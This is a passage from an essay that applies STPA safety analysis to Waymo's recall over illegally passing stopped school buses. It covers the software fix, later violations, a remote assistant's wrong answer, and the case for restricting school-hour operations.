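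An STPA might have suggested the right test in advance. For the command to proceed, the two variables that matter are whether the bus's signals are active and whether the car seems to be in the bus's way. In the row where both are true, one design goal favors moving but the law requires waiting. An analyst can find this row without opening the software, and can then specify tests in which a car appears to block a bus with its stop arm out. This is easier to see in hindsight.

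Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on September 22. The company installed a fix in all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that the update made its vehicles better than human drivers in this situation.

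### What happened after the fix

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In November 2025 it told Waymo of five violations since November 5. On their own, these five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout continued until November 17. Later violations are harder to explain. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot in early December for a four-hour session with two vehicles. "Two or three" more violations followed, and the district's count reached 24 by mid-January.

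One of these had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) but had not yet determined the probable cause.

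In STPA terms, another controller had sent the vehicle an unsafe input. The software fix addressed the conflict between waiting and clearing the way and could not have prevented this. A record that marked the UCA as closed because engineers had removed one cause would have been wrong. A run-time filter might not have helped either, because it would have had to detect the signals, and the vehicle was asking a person about them. ISO 21448 includes remote assistance in its scope, so a safety analysis of the vehicle should also cover the remote assistant's answers.

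On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete. The story lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure appears to be old, because NHTSA had already cited 19 in an email of November 24, 2025. NHTSA keeps its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

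Most incidents could fall after the fix even if it greatly reduced their frequency, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period since then is much longer. The later incidents do show that the fix did not end such incidents entirely. The recall query has not resulted in a finding that the fix is inadequate, but it could lead to another recall.

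Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if correct, but not every incident leads to a citation, and by Waymo's own chronology the first known incident did not. Schools also close for part of that period. The most useful missing number is how often the vehicles met a stopped bus. No failures in 30,000 randomly chosen encounters would put the failure rate below about 0.01%, provided the software did not change in a relevant way.

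### Whether an unbounded controller may be deployed

In November 2025 the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could "guarantee" that its vehicles would obey the law. The district's transport director said Waymo "disagreed". NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped operating during those hours or planned to.

Waymo bases its case on a comparison with human drivers. It claimed to FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it has 12 times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. Human drivers certainly set a poor standard for stopping at school buses. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. If halting Waymo's service moves passengers into cars with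 human drivers, it may not make the children safer.

However, a controller can have a good average over all driving and still have a high rate of one particular UCA. Comparing 24 violations with 7,000 requires knowing how many times each group met a stopped bus. Human drivers also make their mistakes separately, whereas a software release can give every vehicle in the fleet the same fault within weeks.

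The district's demand for a guarantee goes too far in the other direction. No amount of testing can provide one, and a proof would depend on cameras recognizing the bus's signals. Applied generally, this standard would keep almost every learned controller off the road. The proposed hours are a more reasonable demand because anyone can check compliance with a clock, they cover most of the time when school buses are picking up children, and they don't require knowing what the software will do.

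Waymo has accepted limits of this kind for other hazards. When its vehicles risked driving into floodwater on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready when its vehicles risked entering closed freeway construction zones. In both cases, the company could not yet rely on the controller in a known context, so it reduced the vehicles' exposure to that context and kept operating elsewhere.

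This rule also works for reviewers. An analysis that cannot bound the controller's behavior can still support deployment if something outside the controller prevents the UCA, as with the XQ-58A's remote pilot and limiters, or if the operator can keep the system out of the context where the action is unsafe. If neither is possible, the reviewer should reject deployment in that context, however good the average record is. Violations involving school buses continued after Waymo's first fix, so the case for restricting the hours was stronger than the case against, at least until Waymo had evidence from the corrected version.

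The approval should state what would lift such a restriction and what would bring it back. For example, an operator might keep a safety driver on board during school hours until the software had handled 2,995 stopped buses in a row without the driver having to intervene, which would put the failure rate below 0.1%. One violation, or a release that changes how the vehicle predicts other road users, would restart the count.
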